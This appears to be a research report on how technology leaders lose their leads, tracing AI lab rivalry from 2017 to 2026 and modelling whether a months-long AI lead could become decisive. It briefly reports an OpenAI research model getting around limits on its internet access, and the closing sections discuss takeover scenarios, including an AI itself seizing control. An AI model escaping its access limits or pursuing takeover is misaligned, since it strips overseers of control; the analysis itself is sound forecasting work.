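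In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier and about 16 times AMD's data-centre revenue in an earlier quarter. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products, and a margin that high attracts competitors. Huxiu counts about 150 start-ups working on AI chips. Google has begun selling its chips to other companies, and OpenAI is developing its own with Broadcom. Shilov (2026) reports an analyst's forecast that Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028, but adds that this would not necessarily be a problem for Nvidia.

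Nvidia's CUDA software works somewhat like the typeface libraries, because customers can keep using the programs they have written with it on each new generation of chip. Nvidia also introduces a new design almost every year and has secured much of TSMC's advanced capacity. In November, however, it announced that Jensen Huang, the co-founder who ran it throughout its rise, had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. Its October figures predate his resignation, so they can't reflect any harm from it.

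### The cases side by side

The table lists the chip, computing and aerospace cases in order of how long each leader took to lose its lead. "Length of lead" means how long the firm held first place. Many dates are approximate, and "at most" marks cases where the exact year the firm was overtaken is uncertain.

| Leader | Length of lead | Main cause of loss or survival | Years from decisive error to being overtaken | Squandered? |
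|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, personal computers | About 5 years, to 1986 | Division lost its independence; rivals copied the design | 1 (1985–86) | Partly; may not have lasted anyway |
| Arianespace | Most years from the late 1980s to 2016 | Cheaper rival; doubts about reuse | 3 (2014–17) | At most partly |
| Intel, manufacturing | Over a decade, to 2018 | Overambitious 10-nanometre process | 4 (2014–18) | Partly |
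| Nokia, phones | 14 years, to 2012 | Outdated software; managers hid delays | 4, in smartphones (2007–11) | Partly |
| Perkin-Elmer, lithography | Mid-1970s to early 1980s | Misjudged the stepper | 3 to 5 | Not shown |
| De Havilland, jet airliners | 2 years, to 1954 | Metal fatigue that tests missed | 5 (1953–58) | No |
| Boeing, airliners | 7 years, to 2018 | Unsafe flight software | 7 (2012–19) | Mostly, but the lead was tiny |
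| Kasper, lithography | Shared, mid-1970s | Misjudged the proximity aligner | At most 8 (1973–81) | Not shown |
| Seagate, disk drives for PCs | Much of the 1980s | Delayed 3.5-inch drives | At most 8 (1985–93) | Unclear; delay may have paid |
| GCA, lithography | Part of the 1980s | Dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy | At most 10 (1980–90) | Not shown |
| Microsoft, browsers | About 14 years, to 2012 | Stopped improving the product | 11 (2001–12) | Partly |
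| Nikon, lithography | About 11 years, to 2001 | Rival had better research partners | No single error | Unclear |
| Intel, memory chips | Most of the 1970s | Rivals made better, cheaper chips | No single error | Not shown |
| Xerox, personal computers | Years ahead in prototypes only | High cost; few complementary assets | Never led the market | No |
| IBM, mainframes | Over 60 years | Customers' programs ran only on compatible machines | Still ahead | Not lost |
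| Microsoft, PC operating systems | Over 35 years | Compatible programs; business customers | Still ahead | Not lost |
| ASML, lithography | About 25 years | Research partners; new architectures | Still ahead | Not lost |
| TSMC, contract chipmaking | Over 35 years | Many customers share its costs | Still ahead | Not lost |
| Nvidia, AI chips | Over a decade | CUDA; frequent new designs | Still ahead | Not lost |

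Most of the firms in this hand-picked set are included because they are famous or because a researcher had already studied them, so the share that lost first place can't be used to estimate how often leaders in general lose it.

### What made losing a lead slow or fast

In all 11 losses with a datable error, at least a year passed between the error and a rival overtaking the leader. In six of them, it took five years or less. Only the loss of Microsoft's browser lead clearly took more than a decade, and no loss took several decades.

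These delays depend on which error one treats as decisive. Boeing's was seven years counting from 2012, when a test pilot struggled with the software in a simulator, but only one counting from the first crash. The list also leaves out errors after which the leader stayed in first place, and including them would make the typical delay longer.

Aircraft makers were slow to lose their leads partly because a design error can stay hidden until the product is in use. The 737 MAX, for example, first carried passengers in 2017. Airlines also had few alternatives and good reasons not to switch. IBM lost its technical lead in personal computers quickly because rivals could buy the same parts and their machines ran buyers' existing programs. De Havilland's customers could not choose when to switch because regulators withdrew the whole fleet at once.

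Leaders also tend to lose capability before they lose customers. Intel still sold most data-centre processors several years after its manufacturing fell behind TSMC's. Apple's phone software was better than Nokia's in 2007, four years before Nokia lost first place in smartphones. Most of the delays in the table are based on sales, so they probably overstate how long a leader in AI would keep its lead in capability after a serious error.

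A simple formula gives a rough idea of that time. Suppose a leader is L years ahead and, after its error, advances at a fraction f of its rival's speed. The gap closes by 1 − f years every year, so the rival draws level after

L / (1 − f) years.

Intel was up to 3.5 years ahead in 2014 and lost its lead about four years later, which implies it was advancing at only about an eighth of its rivals' speed. An AI developer with a six-month lead would lose it in six months if it stopped completely, and in a year if it advanced at half its rival's speed. But if its own AI systems kept it advancing at least as fast as the rival despite the error, the rival would never catch up.

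## How the lead in AI has changed hands since 2017

Six months would be a long lead in AI by the standards of the past few years. Google was well placed for five years to dominate chatbots, but lost first place to OpenAI in late 2022. OpenAI led for about three years before Google overtook it in November 2025 and Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on a leading measure of capability but still had less revenue.

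### Google's head start

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, so developers can train it efficiently on thousands of chips. Because Google published the design, anyone could use it. OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, released its first transformer-based language model a year later.

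Google also had an early lead in chatbots. In January 2020 its researchers reported that their chatbot, Meena, scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the other chatbots they tested. Google did not release it. Daniel De Freitas, who had led the project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, pressed the company to let the public use its chatbots. They left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company, Character.AI.

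Google's managers had reasons to hesitate. Chatbots made things up and sometimes gave offensive answers, which could harm a company trusted for accurate search results more than it would harm a start-up. The replacement effect was another reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for the search advertising that earned most of Google's profit.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On standard tests, the model behind it was only about as good as PaLM, which Google had described that April but not released. Google therefore lost its lead with the public before it clearly lost its lead in capability. According to The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is in Trouble*, the launch caught Google off guard, and the company declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard included a factual error, and Google's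 parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which was better than anything Google had shown.

This is one of the better-supported cases of a squandered lead. Google had measured its advantage, and two of its engineers had argued at the time for a different choice. It is less certain that an early release would have kept Google ahead, because OpenAI already had the transformer and might have launched ChatGPT sooner in response.

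### Google's recovery

In 2023 Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and in 2024 it paid Character.AI a large licence fee in a deal that brought Shazeer back. In mid-November 2025 it released Gemini 3, which easily beat OpenAI's best model on a set of tests Google chose to publish. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years and was giving it up after two hours with Gemini 3.

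Google's clear lead lasted a few months at most. This time OpenAI declared the code red, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company put several projects on hold until late January to concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, although Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said the model had been in development for months and its timing was not directly related to the code red.

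OpenAI's data help explain how Google caught up. The company scores how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, with lower scores being better. Parekh read the values from a chart that OpenAI published in November 2026. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, barely moved from late 2023 to 2025, then dropped to about 0.76 in 2026. OpenAI also made large gains from teaching its models to reason before answering, which this score does not capture. But for about two years it made little progress in pretraining, which it now considers the best guide to a model's intelligence.

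By August 2026, Google had fallen behind again, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler suspects some mixture of internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. This is an outsider's guess, and we would need internal documents to know whether Google made an avoidable mistake.

### Meta and open-weight models

Meta never had the best model overall, but for about two years it led in open-weight models. Its high point was Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score the best closed model had first reached only 71 days earlier.

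The Chinese lab DeepSeek overtook Meta in the winter of 2024–25 with two models, V3 and R1. Meta's next model, Llama 4, disappointed developers in April 2025, and the company delayed its largest version. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's founder to run a new laboratory. It also tried to recruit researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with very large pay offers.

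The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has no entry from Meta after Llama 3.1. Of the 11 later models it lists up to August 2026, ten are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's. Meta had more money and chips than any of the Chinese labs, so a shortage of resources can't explain why it fell behind. DeepSeek was ahead before Llama 4 came out, which suggests that Meta lost first place because a rival did better work, and then failed to recover because of its own errors.

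### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who led research there when it built GPT-3. They left at the end of 2020 and took their knowledge of how to build large models with them. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

The most detailed account of how OpenAI fell behind comes from a Wall Street Journal article of summer 2026. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026) ("Lead lost, IPO in shadow: how did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?"), attributes OpenAI's troubles to an early misjudgement by its leaders of where the market was going. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had bet that growth would come from people subscribing to ChatGPT. The bigger opportunity turned out to be selling programming tools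 to software developers and the companies that employed them. The main events were these:

- **Autumn 2024.** OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and are therefore well suited to programming. Its researchers trained them to do well on competition problems rather than on the messier work of building software.
- **February 2025.** Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and said it had concentrated on the real-world tasks that businesses use AI for.
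- **Early 2025.** OpenAI let its staff try a new version of Codex, its programming tool. They used it less than executives had hoped, and the executives raised the problem repeatedly.
- **May 2025.** OpenAI released Codex to the public. Many developers found it slow and awkward and chose Anthropic's Claude Code instead. Meanwhile OpenAI's executives were busy fending off Meta's recruiters and repairing relations with Microsoft, their largest investor, and the company was spending scarce computing power on projects such as the video app Sora.
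- **December 2025.** Some employees asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had designed largely for programming, but managers overruled them. Over the holidays, programmers in San Francisco spent hours trying out what Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 could do.

By March 2026, OpenAI's staff were asking a senior executive why a much smaller company kept setting the direction while OpenAI could only react. Simo told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's rise was a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) that OpenAI then missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses.

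In July, Altman wrote on X that the previous 12 months had not been OpenAI's best and that he was mainly responsible. He also gave Time magazine an interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) ("OpenAI's midfield battle"), a Chinese summary of that article, he said the company had clearly made some mistakes and was behind where it had wanted to be in both its products and its pretraining research. OpenAI's pretraining scores support what he said about pretraining. Altman had some reason to criticise the old strategy because he was promoting a fresh start, but he was criticising his own decisions.

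These accounts supply part of what is missing from Pejic's charge that OpenAI squandered its lead. OpenAI did have an early advantage in the reasoning models that programming tools needed, and its executives saw a warning in early 2025, before Claude Code had taken off. But nobody in the summary argued then for putting businesses ahead of ChatGPT's users. People still disagreed about the right choice a year later. In April 2026 an early investor in OpenAI, who saw the move towards programming as the mistake, asked why a company with a billion-user product was "talking about enterprise and code" at all (The Irish Times, *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, 2026).

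Anthropic also did better work. OpenAI's models ranked well, but the company failed to turn them into products that people found good enough. Even ChatGPT's users seemed to care less about capability than before. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that usage once surged whenever OpenAI made a big improvement to the underlying model, and that some staff noticed this changing.

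OpenAI's decline partly reversed in spring 2026, when Anthropic could not meet the demand for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted how much customers could use, and the service got worse. Asplund, in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, describes developers moving back to OpenAI, which had more computing power available. Switching was easy, and Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several companies were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could change supplier as the rankings changed. An airline with hundreds of 737s cannot switch so easily, so an AI developer's customers can probably punish a mistake much faster than Boeing's could.

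### Who was ahead in November 2026

The two companies' positions depend on what one measures:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, November | 174 | 174 |
| Yearly rate of revenue, August | Over $65 billion | About $40 billion |
| Yearly rate of revenue, November | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
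| Value, late November | About $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | About $895 billion | About $750 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in capability. Epoch's index had them tied, while the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on 3 December, according to Raschka. Anthropic's lead in revenue was larger but shrinking. Its revenue was running at about 1.6 times OpenAI's in August, according to Time figures that 爱范儿 quotes, and at about 1.2 times by November, if OpenAI was on course for the $70 billion that Parekh reports.

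Valuation is the least reliable of these measures. OpenAI's figure comes from a private funding round and Anthropic's from its share price in the week after it went public. Pejic writes that Anthropic's shares then rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week. That increase of about a third was enough to lift Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's, although neither company's models had changed.

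Analysts disagree about which two companies are in front. Parekh calls AI a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI because of their current models and revenue. Pejic thinks the race is between Anthropic and Google, partly because OpenAI loses far more money.

Public rankings are also out of date by the time they appear, because the labs have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that scores about 0.73, which is 0.03 better than the company's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was only about 0.02 better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. A tie between public models could therefore hide a lead of several months for either company. Private models matter more for the question of domination, because a lab can use them in its own research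 before anyone else sees them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures the gap between closed and open-weight models by counting back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the day a closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
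| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Any single figure for the lag therefore needs the date it was measured.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index, which Epoch equates to about four months, though the gap was only 5 points on 1 September. The longest of these estimates is six to seven months, for cybersecurity, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

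Mozilla also estimated the gap from METR's data on how long a task a model can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person. It found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. For open-weight models, task length doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends probably won't continue so smoothly, because a closed lab's next release can widen the gap again.

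*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and copy it. They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The study divides the history of language models into three eras, based first on larger models, then on reasoning and then on AI agents. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved.

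This is decent evidence that AI labs are getting faster at copying, but it rests on only two halvings across three eras. Raschka's figures don't shrink as neatly, perhaps because Raschka compares each open model with the first closed model to reach its score, rather than with the model that began the era. Matching a score is also easier than matching a product. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

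### Pauses and suspended releases

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported that night. The government cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

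On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter of the same date, which said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

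Anthropic seems to have kept its lead despite them. In July OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol became popular with developers, and Anthropic responded by giving more people access to Fable. But in late August 爱范儿 still described OpenAI as trying to catch up in both models and revenue. The order may have slowed Anthropic's research, because its foreign employees could not use its best models. Even if all research had stopped, which it did not, Anthropic would have lost less than three weeks.

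In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had chosen to slow down after finding that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so only OpenAI was pausing at that point.

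On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its newest models. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, and that the company would start a new training run rather than resume the one where the incident happened. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October.

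The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If four months is worth 8 points on Epoch's index, 25 days is worth a little under 2. The true effect was probably smaller because other research continued during the pauses. OpenAI was behind in August and level in November, so the pauses at most kept it from taking a narrow lead. Anthropic had also slowed down by then. After incidents with its own models, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused some non-essential training.

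### Counting the changes

New models top one ranking or another every few weeks, so a lead change counts here only if the leading company publicly admitted that a rival had overtaken it or responded to the rival's lead as an emergency. Google's code red in 2022 qualifies, as do OpenAI's code red in 2025 and its later admissions about Anthropic. Meta's expensive reorganisation in 2025 qualifies only as a change in the lead among open-weight models.

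| When | Who lost first place, and to whom | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Google, to OpenAI | Own error: kept its chatbots from the public | Diffusion: Google had published the transformer |
| Winter 2024–25 | Meta, to DeepSeek (open-weight models only) | Rival's better work | Error: a weak next model kept Meta behind |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, to Google | Rival's better work | Error: slow progress in pretraining |
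| First half of 2026 | OpenAI, to Anthropic | Own error: misjudged the market for programming tools | Rival's better work; diffusion through former staff |

By this count, the lead has changed hands four times, twice mainly because of the leader's own error and twice mainly because of a rival's better work. OpenAI led for three years, slightly less than the 3.8-year average that Tellis and colleagues found for personal computer products. Google's second period in the lead was far shorter.

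None of the four changes in the lead was mainly due to diffusion. Copying has kept the followers close, but no open-weight model has led overall. Diffusion still mattered, because OpenAI built its models on Google's published design and Anthropic's founders learned much of their trade at OpenAI.

The last case is the hardest to classify. If Anthropic would have built the better programming tool whatever OpenAI did, the case belongs in the "better work" group, and Google's hesitation is the only change caused mainly by error. The rule probably also overstates the share of changes caused by error, because companies that admit to falling behind tend to explain what they did wrong. It leaves out shorter leads on popular rankings, such as those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025. Most of these arose because a rival released a better model first,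 so including them would raise the number of changes and lower the share caused by error.

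## How large a lead would have to be to become decisive

The leading AI developers are usually months ahead of their rivals, whereas Intel was once years ahead of other chipmakers. Whether a lead of a few months could be enough to dominate the world depends mainly on how fast technology is advancing. At the present pace, it would almost certainly not be enough. If AI systems took over AI research and made technology advance tens of times faster, a lead of less than a year might be enough, but only if the leader kept many of its discoveries to itself.

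### Thirty years of progress in a few months

One argument that a short lead could be decisive comes from Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff is a gradual transition to very powerful AI in which many projects advance together, as opposed to a sudden jump by one of them. Paul Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this and argued that one project could still pull far enough ahead:

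1. At several points in the past 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, for example. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress runs 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 did. If it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) do.
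3. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build an atomic bomb.
4. A leading project could therefore hoard its discoveries until it was 0.3 to 3 years ahead. It would not have to sell them early, because AI companies can live on investors' money for years.

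Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

The first step is hard to test because no country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret and failed, which Kokotajlo attributes to secrets leaking much more easily from a whole economy than from a single AI project. Another objection is that the trailing projects could pool their research. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a coalition that succeeded would itself count as a single project. The second reply is weaker because a coalition of many governments would probably find it harder to agree on dominating the world than one company would.

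### Why faster progress can shrink a lead

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in the last step. He had confused the idea lead with the clock-time lead, which is roughly

leader's private ideas / new ideas the follower gains per year.

Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and the rest of the field publishes 100 new ideas a year. A follower needs a year to gain 100 ideas, so the leader is one year ahead. Then AI speeds up research, and the field publishes 1,000 ideas a year. The leader adds another 100 a year and keeps them secret, so after six months it has 150 private ideas. Its lead in ideas has grown by half, but its lead in time has shrunk from a year to about eight weeks, because a follower can now gain 150 ideas that quickly. At these rates, the leader would need nine years from the speedup to build up 1,000 private ideas and be a year ahead again.

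The clock-time lead would not shrink if every project kept all its ideas secret. Each project would advance only through its own work, and an equally able follower would pass through the same stages as the leader, a fixed time later. If every project's stock of ideas doubles each year, a leader with 200 ideas is a year ahead of a follower with 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind.

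A lead that is shorter in clock time is not necessarily weaker, because each week brings more progress than before. Three years at 1,000 ideas a year produces as many ideas as thirty years at 100 a year, 3,000 in both cases. If being 3,000 ideas ahead makes a lead decisive, the leader in the first example has moved slightly closer, since its lead grew from 100 ideas to 150. One reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the idea lead, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could be a better model. On this view, the lead depends on how many ideas the leader produces and keeps, and faster progress by everyone else does not help the leader.

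Kokotajlo still thought that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The example gives some idea of why. If the field publishes 1,000 ideas a year, a leader responsible for 30% of all new ideas produces about 430 of its own each year. Without leaks, it would have 3,000 private ideas in just under seven years, or in about eight months if research ran ten times faster.

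Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government through AI-assisted lobbying, so it would not have to fight one.

### Two economies that pull apart

Sytsma's model of a decisive economic advantage tracks three main differences between two economic blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Some versions also track other capital, such as factories. Together these differences determine the gap in income per person.

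Each gap changes for several reasons at once. The technology gap, for example, has its own feedback rate, which is negative if copying closes the gap and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma considers rates from −0.30 to +0.50 a year. If nothing else affected the gap, it would halve every 2.3 years at the lowest rate and double every 1.4 years at the highest.

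Three feedback loops can make a lead grow:

- **AI that improves AI.** The technology gap has a positive feedback rate, so it widens by itself.
- **A deployment flywheel.** Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close at a rate of 0.2 a year by themselves. The leader pulls away if the strengths of the two links between them, multiplied together, exceed 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two links of strength 0.9 give 0.81, so the lead grows. Two links of 0.1 give 0.01, so it fades.
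- **Reinvestment in hardware.** The leader spends its extra income on computing hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more from doing so and earn still more.

Sytsma gave the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months and then followed both blocs for 20 years, drawing the other assumptions at random from wide ranges. The table shows the share of the 4,000 runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's:

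| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The two blocs were converging in about a fifth of runs, regardless of the head start's length. The length of the initial lead therefore mattered less than whether being ahead helped the leader get further ahead.

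Even in the runs with extreme results, the leader took years to reach them. Sytsma reports a median of about 14.5 years when the lead grew through deployment and hardware alone, and about 10 years when AI was improving AI, although a few of those runs took only three.

The overall figure of 40% to 60% depends heavily on one assumption. Sytsma drew the technology feedback rate evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, which made it positive in about 62% of runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The model is good evidence that a self-reinforcing lead in AI would usually become enormous within 20 years, but not of how likely such a lead is. Sytsma acknowledges that the positive part of the range has no historical precedent. Its upper limit assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of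 this progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that the leader prevents rivals from copying a quarter of the gain. If the leader protected only an eighth, the limit would fall by half.

Sytsma also let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow the leader's research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in more than 90% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. In this model, then, a fivefold gap is already close to decisive if AI is improving itself. But the model holds the feedback rates constant for 20 years. If followers tried harder to catch up as the gap widened, some of the runaway leads would level off at a very large but finite size.

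These results apply to whole economies rather than companies. An AI company's rival can often buy the same chips and hire the same engineers, which a rival bloc may be unable to do. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries. Even a huge gap in income does not necessarily give the richer side control. The United States does not control North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, even though North Korea's economy is far less than a hundredth the size of America's.

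### Why followers might catch up

Nuclear weapons are one reason to doubt that a modest lead in AI would let anyone dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a leader might first need AI good enough to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent, either by designing new kinds of weapons or by making much better strategic decisions. Being one step ahead might not be enough. If we number successive levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

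Ding and Dafoe expect military strength to depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. This seems a strong point, because a lead in software can grow in weeks, but a country would still need time to build factories and weapons, and its rivals would see at least some of them.

Catching up may also be easier than leading. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each advance at the frontier tends to cost more than the last. If each step costs twice as much as the one before, a follower one step behind can keep pace for half the money. The follower can also train its models on the leader's output. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument from Brundage and Werner, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for it, so these papers are not independent sources for the argument.

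Abiri does add evidence that leads have shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time, and almost 12 times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to rapidly falling costs, openly released models, stolen information and researchers changing jobs. American limits on chip exports may also have pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently.

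These figures show that money and chips alone did not preserve a lead, but they probably exaggerate how completely it disappeared. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, partly because the best models were already close to full marks. The figures also come from a period when people still did most AI research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after AI took it over.

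A follower could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the highest level can stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five within a few months. If theft failed, a government that expected to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. That threat could hold back even a leader with a very large advantage, although the government would risk war.

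Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last objection is that very rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of their AI systems, in which case no company or country would have a decisive advantage. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will dominate, because the AI system itself might. In 2019, Kokotajlo was more worried about an AI in the leading project taking over than about its human owners doing so.

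### What automated research would change

The main reply to the sceptics is that automated AI research could make a lead grow faster than rivals could close it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), as AI takes over more of the research, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the work behind the next one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the strongest form of this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI systems alone set the pace of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so even a small lead would become insurmountable. This conclusion is too strong, because the leader's advantage in ideas can grow while the follower stays a year behind, as the example of complete secrecy shows. If research then runs into a limit, the follower will reach the same limit a year later.

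Even so, a fixed delay of a few months could matter a great deal during very fast growth. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters, assumed that the leading company's rivals were three to nine months behind. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much such a lead might matter. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. The cost of running AI of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

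If the leader and the follower were both on that path, a three-month lead would give the leader 2.2 times the follower's research effort (25^0.25), and a nine-month lead would give it 11 times (25^0.75). The difference in progress would be smaller, because the additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments.

A nine-month lead would meet Kokotajlo's 30-year standard for a decisive lead only if technology advanced 40 times as fast as before, and a three-month lead only if it advanced 120 times as fast. Forethought expects advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, a nine-month lead would be worth seven and a half years of earlier progress. That could be a large military advantage, but it is only a quarter of Kokotajlo's standard. Forethought also expects less acceleration in fields that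 need slow or expensive experiments, which may include much of weapons development.

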